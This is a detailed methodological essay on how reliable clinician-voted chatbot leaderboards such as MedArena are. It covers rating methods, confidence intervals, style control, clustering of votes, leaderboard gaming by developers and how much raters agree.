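In April, the team wrote that clinicians significantly preferred Google's Gemini models to others such as GPT-4o and o1. By November, the best Gemini model's lead over GPT-4o was no longer significant, and GPT-4o scored 96 points above Gemini 2.0 Flash. One company's chatbots ranged from the top of the list to the bottom, so the company's name was a poor guide to what clinicians would prefer.

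Several of the ranked chatbots had been shut down or soon would be when the snapshot was taken on November 1, 2025. Google had shut down Gemini 1.5 Flash on September 29, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives October 28 as the retirement date for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On November 4, Google announced that it would shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the top-ranked chatbot, on December 2. Gemini 2.0 Flash followed in June 2026, and OpenAI will withdraw the ranked version of GPT-4o on January 14, 2027. Developers now offer Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Fable 5.2 and the GPT-6 family. Wu and colleagues point out that MedArena can keep adding new chatbots, but the ranking they published in 2026 includes none of these newer models.

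The short, aging list also makes the ranking hard to check against other tests. In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) ranked 71 language models by their answers to medical exam questions, giving more credit for questions that best separate strong models from weak ones. When they compared their ranking with other leaderboards, it shared 36 models with Chatbot Arena's medical ranking but only three with MedArena's. Those three came in the same order in the exam ranking and on MedArena, but three models can be ordered in only six ways, so a match would happen by chance one time in six.

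### Where Elo and Bradley–Terry part

Elo and Bradley–Terry rank the same four chatbots at the top, in the same order. Their ratings differ most for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which scores 979 under Elo and 810 under Bradley–Terry (792 on the main leaderboard), probably because Elo ratings move slowly from their starting value.

The intervals differ even more. Gemini 1.5 Flash has the widest Bradley–Terry interval of the ten chatbots, 576 to 951, and the narrowest Elo interval, 961 to 994. With a *K* of 4, the Elo rating of a chatbot with only a few votes barely moves from 1000, whichever of those votes the bootstrap draws. The narrow Elo interval therefore reflects a shortage of votes rather than certainty about the rating.

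Wu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between the two sets of ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The ten pairs of ratings in their comparison table give only about 0.81, or 0.99 without Gemini 1.5 Flash. The published number may come from a different set of chatbots. Either way, a single correlation is a poor summary, because the two sets agree almost perfectly on nine chatbots, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's rating depends almost entirely on the choice of method.

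Elo also compresses the rest of the scale. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 200 points under Elo and by 257 under Bradley–Terry. Gemini's expected share of the votes between the two models is therefore 76% under Elo and 81% under Bradley–Terry.

### Which figure to cite

Anyone who wants to quote the winner's rating has three Bradley–Terry figures to choose from, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet has two different Elo ratings.

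| Place in the paper | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running text | 1110 | 848, labeled as Elo | 262 |
| Main leaderboard, Bradley–Terry | 1128 | 865 | 263 |
| Supplement, Bradley–Terry | 1139 | 882 | 257 |
| Supplement, Elo | 1102 | 902 | 200 |

The gaps between the two ratings explain most of the confusion. In the first three rows, both ratings rise by 11 to 18 points at a time while the gap between them hardly changes. This is what happens when someone fits nearly the same votes but chooses a different starting point for the scale. The gaps also suggest that the 848 in the text is a mislabeled Bradley–Terry rating, since it fits the Bradley–Terry gap and is far from the Elo one.

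The choice of chatbots may explain the different starting points. The ten ratings in the supplement average 1000, while the ten on the main leaderboard average 983. If the main fit included all twelve chatbots and set their average at 1000, the two missing ones would have to average 1085. That would put them near the top, where Wu and colleagues place GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in their discussion. It would also explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro is in the abstract's top three but not in the table, since the team could have rated it and then withheld the rating for lack of votes.

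Other mismatches have no such explanation. Wu and colleagues count 357 users who voted at least once, but their chart of votes per clinician covers 305. They list three Google models in the text and four elsewhere, so the text names eleven models in total rather than twelve. According to a heading in the March slides, preferred answers took longer to generate, but the medians below it are 16.2 seconds for preferred answers and 17.6 for the others.

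None of this looks serious enough to overturn the ranking, but it makes single scores risky to cite. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's score of 1110 can't be compared with anything, even within the same paper, but its lead of about 260 Bradley–Terry points over Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2025 holds in all three versions.

### The reasons clinicians gave

Clinicians explained 153 of their votes, or 9.7%. GPT-4o-mini sorted each explanation into one category. About a third concerned depth and detail, a fifth accuracy and clinical validity, and a tenth references and up-to-date guidelines. The rest concerned presentation and clarity or fit none of these categories. Wu and colleagues write in their abstract that clinicians cited depth and clarity more often than accuracy. In the body of the paper, accuracy ranks second, behind depth but ahead of clarity, so the claim is correct for depth but not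 for clarity, unless it refers to the two combined.

When doctors explain a vote, they name what set the two answers apart. If both chatbots give the correct treatment for asthma, accuracy can't decide the vote, so the doctor will mention the fuller explanation or the better layout. Frequent comments about detail are what one would expect if most pairs of answers were both more or less right, so they don't show that doctors care more about detail than about accuracy.

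The sorting probably undercounts accuracy as well. In an example from the March slides, a clinician complained that both chatbots had misidentified a structure inside a brain cell, and described what the image really showed. The slides list this comment under depth and specificity, and the later paper lists a complaint that a chatbot cited a nonexistent reference under references, but both complaints are about accuracy. Roughly 51 explanations are listed under depth and 31 under accuracy, so moving ten from depth to accuracy would make the two about equal.

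The reasons also varied with the task. Depth and detail accounted for 75% of the reasons on paperwork and practical questions, and clarity for 60% on patient communication. This is plausible, since insurance appeals need supporting facts and messages to patients plain words. But these tasks made up a small part of the questions and only one vote in ten came with a reason, so each percentage may be based on only a handful of votes.

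### Bold text, lists and length

Preferred answers were a median of 582 characters longer than rejected ones, a highly significant difference. To find out whether length itself won votes, Wu and colleagues applied style control with five features. They standardized each feature, so each coefficient gives the effect of a typical difference (one standard deviation) between two answers. The last column of the table below converts each coefficient into a chance of winning when the two chatbots are otherwise equal.

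| More of this feature | Coefficient | 95% interval | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +0.63 | 0.30 to 1.01 | 65% |
| Lists | −0.40 | −0.75 to −0.05 | 40% |
| Length | +0.12 | −0.07 to 0.32 | 53% |
| Citations | +0.11 | −0.10 to 0.32 | 53% |
| Headers | +0.09 | −0.06 to 0.22 | 52% |

Only bold text and lists were significantly associated with winning individual votes. The effect of bold text equals about 110 points on the usual rating scale, more than four times the leader's advantage over GPT-4o.

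The effect of style control on the ranking depends on how much the chatbots differ in style. With style control, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking falls from 1139 to 1093 while GPT-4o falls only from 1119 to 1110, so GPT-4o takes the lead among the ten chatbots in the table. The other eight keep their places. In the text, Wu and colleagues rank Gemini 2.5 Pro first after the correction and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking third. The table omits Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it is consistent with the text if Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks just above GPT-4o.

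Correcting for style changes the gaps between scores more than it changes the ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gains 50 points, and its deficit to Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking shrinks from 257 points to 161. By this estimate, style accounts for more than a third of the apparent difference in quality between them. Claude's predicted share of their head-to-head votes rises from 19% to 28%.

Wu and colleagues base their conclusion largely on a correlation of 0.96 between the ratings with and without style control. This is a lenient test because clinicians liked some chatbots on the list much more than others. As long as those chatbots stay far apart, the correlation will be high even if the top two change places. The conclusion holds for the middle and bottom of the list, where the order stays the same after the correction, but not for first place, which is the result most people will remember. The intervals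 for the top two overlap heavily in both versions, though, so the votes don't show that GPT-4o is better either.

The effect of length was not significant, but its interval extends to 0.32, so an effect worth about 56 points can't be ruled out. Style control also can't separate length from strength when a chatbot's answers hardly vary in length. Citations have the same problem, because only three of the twelve chatbots can search for sources and cite them.

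The measure of lists is even cruder. The team counted every hyphen or asterisk followed by a space, the marks that begin a bullet point. This misses numbered lists. If applied as described, it also counts many bold phrases as list items, because chatbots put asterisks on both sides of bold text and a space often follows. The measures of bold text and lists would then overlap, and the model would have trouble separating their effects. It is therefore risky to read the negative coefficient for lists as a sign that doctors dislike them.

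Whether a leaderboard should remove the effect of bold text depends on why bold text wins votes, because style control removes the whole effect, whatever its cause. Some bold text may only make a mediocre answer look authoritative, but bold text also helps a clinician who has 55 seconds for two long answers find the drug and the dose quickly.

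## How certain the order is

The votes don't show whether Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking or GPT-4o leads MedArena. More votes could show which model leads, but not whether its answers are correct. The first is a question of precision and the second of validity. A ranking is precise if it would hardly change if similar clinicians voted again on similar questions, and valid if it measures what the reader wants to know. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is precise but not valid, however many times you weigh yourself.

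MOOVE has 26,804 votes, about 17 times as many as MedArena. Elhassan and colleagues expect more votes to narrow the intervals around its ratings but not to make preference a better guide to safety.

### Resampling the votes

The direct way to measure precision would be to run MedArena many times with new clinicians and see how much the ratings moved. Since nobody can do that, analysts imitate it with the votes they have. For MedArena's 1,571 votes, the bootstrap works like this:

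1. Draw one vote at random, copy it and put it back. Continue until there are 1,571 copies. Some votes will appear two or three times, and about 37% won't appear at all.
2. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to the copies and write down every chatbot's rating.
3. Do this 1,000 times.
4. Sort each chatbot's 1,000 ratings and cut off the 25 lowest and the 25 highest. What remains is the 95% bootstrap interval.

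The rating of a chatbot with few votes varies widely from one repetition to the next, which is why Gemini 1.5 Flash's interval is about 400 points wide. Wu and colleagues ran only 100 repetitions for their style-controlled ratings, so each end of those intervals depends on the two or three most extreme fits.

The interval reflects only chance variation in which votes were collected. If most of the voters were neurologists, every resample would also consist mostly of neurologists' votes, so the interval would not widen to account for that imbalance.

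### Overlapping intervals

Two chatbots' ratings can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. Suppose each rating has a margin of 35 points either way, and the errors are independent. The intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 70 points. But the margin on the gap itself is √(35² + 35²), or about 50 points, because one rating is unlikely to be far too high just when the other is far too low. A gap of 60 points would therefore be significant at the usual 5% level. A better test than checking for overlap is to calculate the gap in each resample and count how often it changes sign.

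*CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) gives a worked example using 211 invented votes on five AI systems that operate a computer. System A is rated 1140 (interval 1073 to 1206) and system B is rated 1050 (988 to 1111), so their intervals overlap by 38 points. When Kovuru and Jannu repeatedly drew a random rating for each system from its own margin of error, A came first in 97.3% of the draws.

That figure is slightly too high. The five ratings have a fixed average, so an error that raises A's rating must lower others, and the gaps between ratings vary more than they would if each rating were drawn separately. Kovuru and Jannu call ignoring this link cautious, but in their example it makes A's lead look more certain than it is. With the link included, A beats B in about 96% of draws, which corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.08. A is probably better, but the evidence doesn't meet the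 usual threshold of 0.05.

MedArena reports both intervals and p-values, and they aren't fully consistent. The intervals for GPT-4o and Perplexity's chatbot, in second and third place, don't overlap, which would normally mean a p-value well below 0.01, but the published p-value is 0.047. Wu and colleagues based their p-values on win rates rather than ratings, which may explain the difference. They also tested nine pairs of neighboring chatbots in the ranking. If no neighbors really differed and the tests were independent, there would still be a 37% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The non-overlapping intervals are better evidence for the gap between second and third place than the p-value.

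Chatbot Arena has also used intervals to assign ranks. According to Huang and colleagues, a chatbot's rank is one plus the number of chatbots whose whole interval lies above its own. On MedArena, this rule would put two chatbots in joint first place and six in joint third. It would also put Gemini 1.5 Flash sixth and Claude 3.5 Sonnet eighth, although Gemini 1.5 Flash has the lower rating. Gemini 1.5 Flash would rank higher because it has few votes, which makes its interval so wide that fewer chatbots have intervals entirely above it.

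### How many votes it takes

Suppose doctors really prefer A to B in a share *p* of the votes that have a winner. The number of direct votes needed to detect this is about

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference. For a chatbot that wins 55% of the time, the fraction is about 1.4 divided by 0.05, or 28, and squaring that gives roughly 780 votes.

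| True win rate | Rating gap | Direct votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 |
| 60% | 70 | 190 |
| 65% | 108 | 85 |
| 70% | 147 | 47 |
| 75% | 191 | 29 |

Halving the win rate's distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number of votes needed to confirm a gap. MedArena's top two chatbots are 25 points apart. To confirm a gap of that size from direct comparisons, clinicians would have to pick a winner between those two about 1,500 times, which is nearly as many votes as the site collected for all twelve chatbots.

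MedArena has only about 24 votes for each of its 66 possible pairs of models. If all 24 votes had a winner, one model would need at least 18 of them for the difference to be statistically significant. Some votes are ties or "prefer neither", so the typical pair has fewer than 24 decisive votes. Getting 780 votes for every pair would take about 52,000 votes in total.

A site can use fewer votes if it pairs closely matched chatbots. Kovuru and Jannu calculate that a comparison one side wins 90% of the time gives roughly a third as much information about the gap between the two scores as an even one. Their system therefore favors close matches, whereas MedArena draws its pairs at random.

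### What other opponents add

The Bradley–Terry model also compares two chatbots indirectly, through their results against a third. An indirect comparison gives about half as much information as a direct one, because it combines the errors of two results.

With twelve chatbots, each pair can be compared directly and through each of the ten others. If all the chatbots are about equally strong and meet equally often, each indirect comparison adds half as much evidence as the direct one, for a total of 1 + 10 × ½ = 6 times the direct evidence. MedArena's 24 votes per pair then count as about 143. By Kovuru and Jannu's formula, the 95% margin on a rating gap is at least 681 divided by the square root of the number of votes, so the indirect comparisons would cut it from about 140 points to 57. That is enough to separate the top of the MedArena list from the bottom but not first place from second.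 Detecting a 55% win rate for every pair would still take about 8,600 votes in total, more than five times what the site had.

These savings depend on the Bradley–Terry model being right. *The Leaderboard Illusion* names three conditions: the votes on each chatbot must be a representative sample, preferences must not form cycles, and a chain of comparisons must connect all the chatbots. The chain must include wins in both directions. If one group of chatbots has never lost to another, the votes put no upper limit on the gap between their scores.

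In one simulation, four chatbots competed on two kinds of task, and their final order depended on whether chatbot D left halfway through. Chatbot B had a 90% chance of beating D on the first task but only 20% on the second. The first 1,000 contests came mostly from the first task and the next 1,000 mostly from the second. When D left, its earlier results stayed in the data, but it could no longer show its strength on the second task. In another simulation, seven chatbots played 2,000 contests. The fitted order was right when every pair could meet, but four chatbots were misplaced when most pairs never met.

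Both problems are realistic for clinician platforms. On MOOVE, doctors in each specialty chose chatbots relevant to their own work, so different chatbots faced different tasks. Suppose heart specialists compare A with B on ECG tracings, while pediatricians compare B with C on written cases. The model will still forecast A against C, but B's strength on tracings may be a poor guide to its strength on written cases. If MedArena retired all its old chatbots and replaced them at once, no vote would connect the new ones with the old ranking.

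### Many votes from one clinician

The calculations so far treat votes as independent, but votes from the same clinician are not, and votes on the same question may not be either. *RankJudge* (2026), which tests language models as judges of conversations, points out that one ambiguous pair of conversations can mislead many judges at once.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a standard correction, called the design effect:

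design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the average number of results in a cluster, such as one clinician's votes, and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same cluster. Clustering multiplies the number of votes needed by this factor, and the width of an interval by its square root. Even a tiny correlation matters in large clusters. In one comparison of two chatbots on 12,032 exam questions from 14 subjects, the correlation within a subject was only 0.0002, but with about 860 questions per subject, the design effect was 1.19.

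Clinician sites have a few very active voters, so using the average number of votes per clinician understates the design effect. Suppose 300 clinicians cast two votes each and 50 cast 20 each, for 1,600 votes in all. Suppose also that the correlation between votes by the same clinician is 0.1, an illustrative figure because Wu and colleagues don't report one. The average clinician casts 4.6 votes, which gives a design effect of about 1.4. But most votes come from the busy clinicians, so the average vote comes from someone who cast about 13, which gives a design effect of 2.2. The 1,600 votes then carry as much information as about 720 independent ones, and the intervals should be about 50% wider than if all the votes were independent.

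The bootstrap can allow for this even if *ρ* is unknown. The analyst draws whole clinicians rather than single votes, and keeps all the votes each one cast. A clinician with 40 votes may then be missing from one resample and appear three times in the next. If those 40 votes lean the same way, the ratings will vary more between resamples and the intervals will be wider. Little will change if the clinician's votes are as varied as everyone else's.

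*What Proves You Wrong* (2026) shows how much clustering widened the intervals in a study that ranked language models by their research proposals. The study had 1,200 comparisons in 200 groups of six, and the comparisons in each group used the same background literature and the same four proposals. Resampling whole groups made the intervals 11% to 27% wider than resampling single comparisons. The most common order stayed the same, so clustering does not always change a clear ranking. But these groups were small and equal in size, unlike the sets of votes that clinicians cast on an open website.

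Kovuru and Jannu use a formula instead. For each vote, they subtract the expected result from the actual one, then add up the differences for each judge. A judge's votes add little uncertainty if these differences cancel out and a lot if they all have the same sign. The method needs more judges than systems. If only three people had cast the 211 votes in their example, Kovuru and Jannu would have published no interval, which is a sensible rule for any small site.

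Elhassan and colleagues resampled single votes for MOOVE's intervals, and Wu and colleagues don't say which method they used. The choice could matter more on MOOVE, where the average clinician cast about 36 votes. A correlation of 0.05 between a clinician's votes would make its intervals about two-thirds wider. MOOVE's votes also cover 9,236 prompts, or about three votes per prompt. If different clinicians judged the same prompt, resampling clinicians wouldn't account for the link between their votes, and the analyst would have to allow for shared prompts as well. This is less of a problem on MedArena because clinicians write their own questions, so keeping a clinician's votes together mostly keeps the votes on a question together too.

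Other arenas have the same gap in their analysis. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French chatbot arena Compar:IA, acknowledges that its main intervals can't account for people who voted repeatedly. It also resampled votes by week, but describes this as a check on changes over time, not a substitute for grouping votes by user.

### Removing two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues looked for fragile rankings in another way. They asked whether removing a very small number of votes, chosen to do the most damage, would change who comes first. Trying every possible set is hopeless, since there are about 1.65 billion ways to pick just two votes from 57,477. So they took a shortcut:

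1. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes and pick two chatbots with close ratings.
2. Estimate how much the gap between them would change if each vote disappeared, including votes on other chatbots.
3. Remove the few votes that do most to keep the leader ahead.
4. Refit the model exactly and check whether the order has changed.

Every reversal they report is real because of the exact refit. But the estimate in the second step can miss some reversals, so a ranking that passes may still be fragile.

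On Chatbot Arena, removing two of 57,477 votes (0.003%) was enough to replace one version of GPT-4 with another at the top. The new leader had lost those two votes to much weaker chatbots, ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing three votes changed which chatbots were in the top five.

| Source of the contests | Total | Removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
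| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, language-model votes | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

The ranking from MT-bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups, was the most robust of the chatbot rankings. Huang and colleagues think this is likely because its designers chose questions that separate strong chatbots from weak ones, and because experts cast the human votes. If expert voting does help, that is good news for clinician platforms, whose voters are also experts.

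But expertise can't be the whole reason, because their own results show that MT-bench remained much sturdier than the crowdsourced arenas when a language model replaced the human judges. They also found that rankings are more fragile when the top ratings are close, and MT-bench compares only six chatbots, which leaves more room for a wide gap at the top. MedArena has expert voters, but it lacks MT-bench's fixed questions and its top ratings are close.

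Huang and colleagues picked the two votes, 0.003% of the total, for their effect on the Chatbot Arena ranking. Ordinary sampling error is random, so their result doesn't mean that the ranking was 99.997% likely to be wrong, or that a new sample of votes would usually change the leader. When they removed 1% of the votes at random, about 575, the same chatbot stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. When they removed 0.1% at random, it stayed first in 97. On all the other leaderboards they tested, the leader stayed first in every trial that removed 1% at random.

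A lead can be statistically significant and still fail the worst-case test. Suppose A beats B by 502,000 votes to 498,000. The lead of 4,000 is four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be luck. But removing 4,001 of A's wins, just 0.4% of all the votes, puts B ahead. The test shows how few votes a conclusion depends on, and which ones. On a clinician site, someone could then read those conversations and check for a misclick, a broken answer or an unusual preference. Unlike the ordinary bootstrap, the test also doesn't require the votes to be independent.

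Huang and colleagues did not test MedArena, MOOVE or any other clinician leaderboard. The percentage of votes that must be removed to change the ranking would probably be higher for MedArena than for Chatbot Arena, even if MedArena's ranking were no sturdier, because one vote is 0.06% of its 1,571. The number of votes removed would be more informative than the percentage.

### Publishing only the best of many versions

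The bootstrap also assumes that nobody chose which ratings to publish after seeing them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that some companies did this on Chatbot Arena, where developers could test private versions of a chatbot under false names and make only the best one public. Between January and March 2025, the research team found 27 private chatbots from Meta, shortly before the release of Llama 4, and ten from Google. These counts are approximate because the team identified the owners by asking the chatbots who had made them.

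This practice raises scores even if all the versions are equally good, because each rating is partly luck and the company keeps the highest. To show this, the team entered the same chatbot twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other chatbots between them. In a second test, two different versions of a larger chatbot scored 1059 and 1097, with nine chatbots between them.

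LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the 17-point difference is ordinary noise. This is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint that a company may pick the higher of two noisy scores. With margins of about 21 points, picking the higher-scoring of two identical copies gains about 6 points on average. The 17-point difference is a poor estimate of the usual gain because it came from a single trial.

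The two sides disagree more about the benefit of testing many versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures from its simulation, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that the gain depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the paper's team chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes come in. It is more convincing on luck, since new votes do dilute a lucky start. It also argues that any larger gain must come from a better chatbot, but a version that wins on Chatbot Arena may only suit that site's voters and questions.

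Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Eight of the 13 people who wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion* worked at Cohere, which had chatbots on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena said that every developer could test several versions and that its policy had been public since March 2024. It also said that if a company had tested more than ten versions at the same time, it would label a score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

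Selective submission isn't possible on MedArena, which excludes unreleased chatbots. If it admitted private versions, developers would benefit more than on Chatbot Arena. The leader's rating has a standard error of about 20 points, so the best of ten identical versions with that much uncertainty would score about 30 points too high, which is more than the gap between first and second place. New votes would hardly help, because at the mid-2025 pace of about two votes a week, each chatbot would need more than two years to double its total.

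Other complaints in *The Leaderboard Illusion* apply more closely to clinician platforms. On some days, a single Google or OpenAI chatbot took part in up to 34% of Chatbot Arena's contests, compared with at most 3.3% for the small company Reka. MedArena avoids such favoritism by drawing chatbots at random, but those that joined late still have fewer votes. Chatbot Arena had also stopped showing 205 of its 243 public chatbots, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. A clinician site could avoid this confusion by publishing when each chatbot joined and left and how many votes each pair received.

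When a site sends clinicians' prompts to a developer's servers, the developer can also learn from the questions voters ask. *The Leaderboard Illusion* tested this by varying the share of Chatbot Arena data in a small chatbot's training. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the chatbot's win rate against a fixed opponent from 23.5% to 49.9% on questions taken from the site. Its score on a general knowledge exam fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena replied that the experiment used 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge, so it doesn't measure the gain on the live site. MedArena's few votes give developers little to train on, but developers would have more reason to try if hospitals began to buy chatbots by their rank.

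## How the choice of raters changes the ranking

Changing the mix of raters can reverse a ranking even if no doctor's preferences change. Suppose generalists prefer chatbot A to chatbot B in 60% of their votes, while specialists prefer A in only 30%. If generalists cast 70% of the votes, A wins 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 51% and leads by 7 Elo points. If each group casts half of the votes, A wins 45% and trails by 35 Elo points.

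The mix of votes depends on how often each group votes as well as on who signs up. If generalists make up 70% of a site's members but each specialist votes twice as often, generalists cast only 54% of the votes and A trails with 46%. If the site published separate results for each group, a hospital could calculate the result for its own mix of staff. With 60% generalists, for example, A would win 48%.

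### Why doctors disagree

Votes on the same two answers can differ because a doctor is inconsistent, choosing A today and B two weeks later. They can also differ because two doctors, each consistent, want different things from an answer. A whole group, such as specialists, may also lean one way on average.

Inconsistent voting mostly makes the gaps between chatbots look too small. Suppose doctors prefer chatbot A to chatbot B 60% of the time but press the wrong button in one vote out of ten. A gets 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58% of the votes, and its lead shrinks from 70 Elo points to 56. The order stays the same as long as mistakes are equally common in both directions. Differences between individual doctors average out when many of them vote, but differences between groups of doctors average out only if the mix of voters matches the mix of doctors who will use the chatbot.

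Elhassan and colleagues point out that experts may differ because a question is ambiguous or because they make different assumptions about risk and context, so disagreement does not always mean that a rater made an error. A site that discarded every disputed vote could therefore lose the cases where a chatbot's answer most needs to be careful.

*Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues, 2025) measured each doctor's consistency over time separately from agreement between doctors. Three doctors compared answers from different models, then repeated the work two weeks later without seeing their earlier choices. About 83% of their labels stayed the same. The paper also reports intraclass correlations, which estimate how much of the variation in ratings comes from the items being rated rather than from the raters, with 1 meaning perfect consistency.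 The three doctors scored 0.93, 0.65 and 0.60 against their own earlier ratings. Agreement between the doctors on which of two models was more factual was much lower, with a correlation of 0.08 and an interval that included zero.

These doctors had fairly stable opinions that differed from their colleagues'. Making the result more representative would take more doctors, since asking the same three to vote again would help little.

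### When the raters work for a contestant

CLEVER's doctors also had a tie to one of the developers whose models they rated. John Snow Labs, a healthcare AI company, ran the study and had trained two of the three models, one small and one medium-sized. The third was GPT-4o. The test had 500 newly written cases, split among summarizing clinical text, finding facts in patient notes, interpreting research and answering open medical questions. In each comparison, the doctors judged which answer was more factual, more clinically relevant and more concise, and they could also choose "neutral" or "none".

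On summaries, the doctors found the company's small model more factual in 47% of cases and GPT-4o more factual in 25%. On open medical questions, the small model led by 5 percentage points on factuality but did not beat GPT-4o on relevance.

The paper describes the doctors as employees in one place and as external contractors in another, and says that they had worked with the company before. Kocaman and colleagues sensibly hid the models' names, shuffled the answers and used raters who had never seen the models' output. These precautions make deliberate favoritism difficult, but the company still chose the raters, the tasks and the criteria. Kocaman and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have done well on one criterion, conciseness, because the company trained them to be brief. The result is also most reliable for conciseness, the quality that matters least to a patient, because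 the doctors agreed with each other most on it. They agreed least on factuality.

The panel was also narrow, consisting of a professor of pathophysiology, a neurologist and a blood and cancer specialist. All three judged every task regardless of specialty, which Kocaman and colleagues suspect explains the many "neutral" votes in specialized areas. The study reasonably supports the conclusion that these three doctors liked the small model's summaries, but it is weak evidence of what other doctors would prefer.

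### How many raters are enough

For *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, Kremer, Knitza and colleagues (2026) asked German patient organizations for the 20 most important questions about each of four diseases, including lupus. They put the 80 questions to Claude 4.0 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google Search, whose AI Overview supplied the answer. Without knowing which system had written each answer, five rheumatologists ranked the four answers to each question and graded them for correctness, empathy and clarity.

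The intraclass correlation was 0.109 for one physician and 0.379 for the mean of all five. The second number follows from the first by the Spearman–Brown formula, which two British psychologists published independently in 1910. If *r* is the reliability of one rater, a fraction *r* of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between answers and the remaining 1 − *r* is noise or personal taste. Averaging *k* raters leaves the first part alone and divides the second by *k*. The reliability of the average is therefore

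R = r / (r + (1 − r)/k)

With *r* = 0.109 and *k* = 5, this gives 0.109 / (0.109 + 0.178) = 0.38. Solving the formula for *k* gives the number of raters needed for a chosen reliability:

k = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))

| Reliability of the average | Physicians needed |
|---|---|
| 0.38 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 33 |

A common target is 0.8, so this study would have needed about 33 rheumatologists instead of five. The 95% interval for *r* runs from 0.091 to 0.129, which gives a range of about 27 to 40 rheumatologists. The formula assumes that the extra physicians would be similar to the first five, so it can't show what would happen if the panel added family doctors with different priorities.

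The correlation was low even though the physicians didn't give wildly different grades. Average grades for medical correctness ranged only from 1.23 to 1.98 on a scale where 1 is excellent and 5 is inadequate. When nearly all answers are good, they differ little in quality, so most of the variation in grades comes from small differences in the raters' taste. The same five physicians' grades would probably correlate more strongly on a set that mixed excellent answers with dangerous ones.

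Despite this, the physicians had a clear favorite. They ranked Gemini first for 63% of the answers and Google last for 57%. The patients, five for each disease, agreed with each other about as little as the physicians did, but they also favored Gemini, ranking it first 59% of the time and Google last 55%. Google did poorly partly because it gave no answer to eight of the 80 questions, and the team automatically ranked it last for each of these.

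### Twelve clinicians and six systems

The same contrast appears in a study by Vishwanath and colleagues that compared general models with clinical tools and caused a public dispute in 2026. The first version, posted in December 2025, used no human raters. According to the study's *Peer Review File*, a reviewer for *Nature Medicine* objected that this design was circular, because OpenAI had made HealthBench (the test of health conversations), the model that graded the answers, and the model that came first. The editors asked for a blinded evaluation by clinicians, and the team added one.

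The study used 100 queries that clinicians had typed into a GPT chatbot during routine care at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. Six systems answered them, and twelve US clinicians graded the answers without knowing their source. Three randomly chosen raters assessed each answer, for a total of 1,800 assessments. They scored each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, instead of voting between answers. They also flagged harmful or made-up content.

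| System | Kind | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General model | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | General model | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General model | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | Search summary | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | Clinical tool | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | Clinical tool | 3.17 |

Every significant difference was between one of the top three systems and one of the bottom three. OpenEvidence had the lowest clarity score, 2.84, and UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the queries. The systems did not differ significantly in harmful or made-up content.

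How well the clinicians agreed depends on what they had to agree about:

| Judgment | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The score of a single answer | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.10–0.20 |
| The same score, give or take one point | Share of ratings | 89–95% |
| Acceptable (3–4) or unacceptable (1–2) | Adjusted kappa | 0.55–0.83 |
| Harmful or not | Adjusted kappa | 0.86 |
| Made-up content or not | Adjusted kappa | 0.95 |
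| The order of the six systems | Kendall's W | 0.651 |

Alpha, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kendall's W is 1 if all raters rank the systems in the same order and close to 0 if their rankings are unrelated. The team reports that all twelve clinicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools.

Twelve clinicians can disagree on most single answers (an alpha of 0.10 to 0.20) and still produce similar rankings (a W of 0.651) because each clinician's ranking is based on many answers. Each clinician graded about 150 answers, or 25 from each system. Suppose one system is 0.3 points better than another, roughly the gap between the two halves of the table, and single scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.8. If a clinician compares one answer from each system, the better system scores higher only about 60% of the time. If the clinician compares averages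 of 25 answers, the better system scores higher about 91% of the time.

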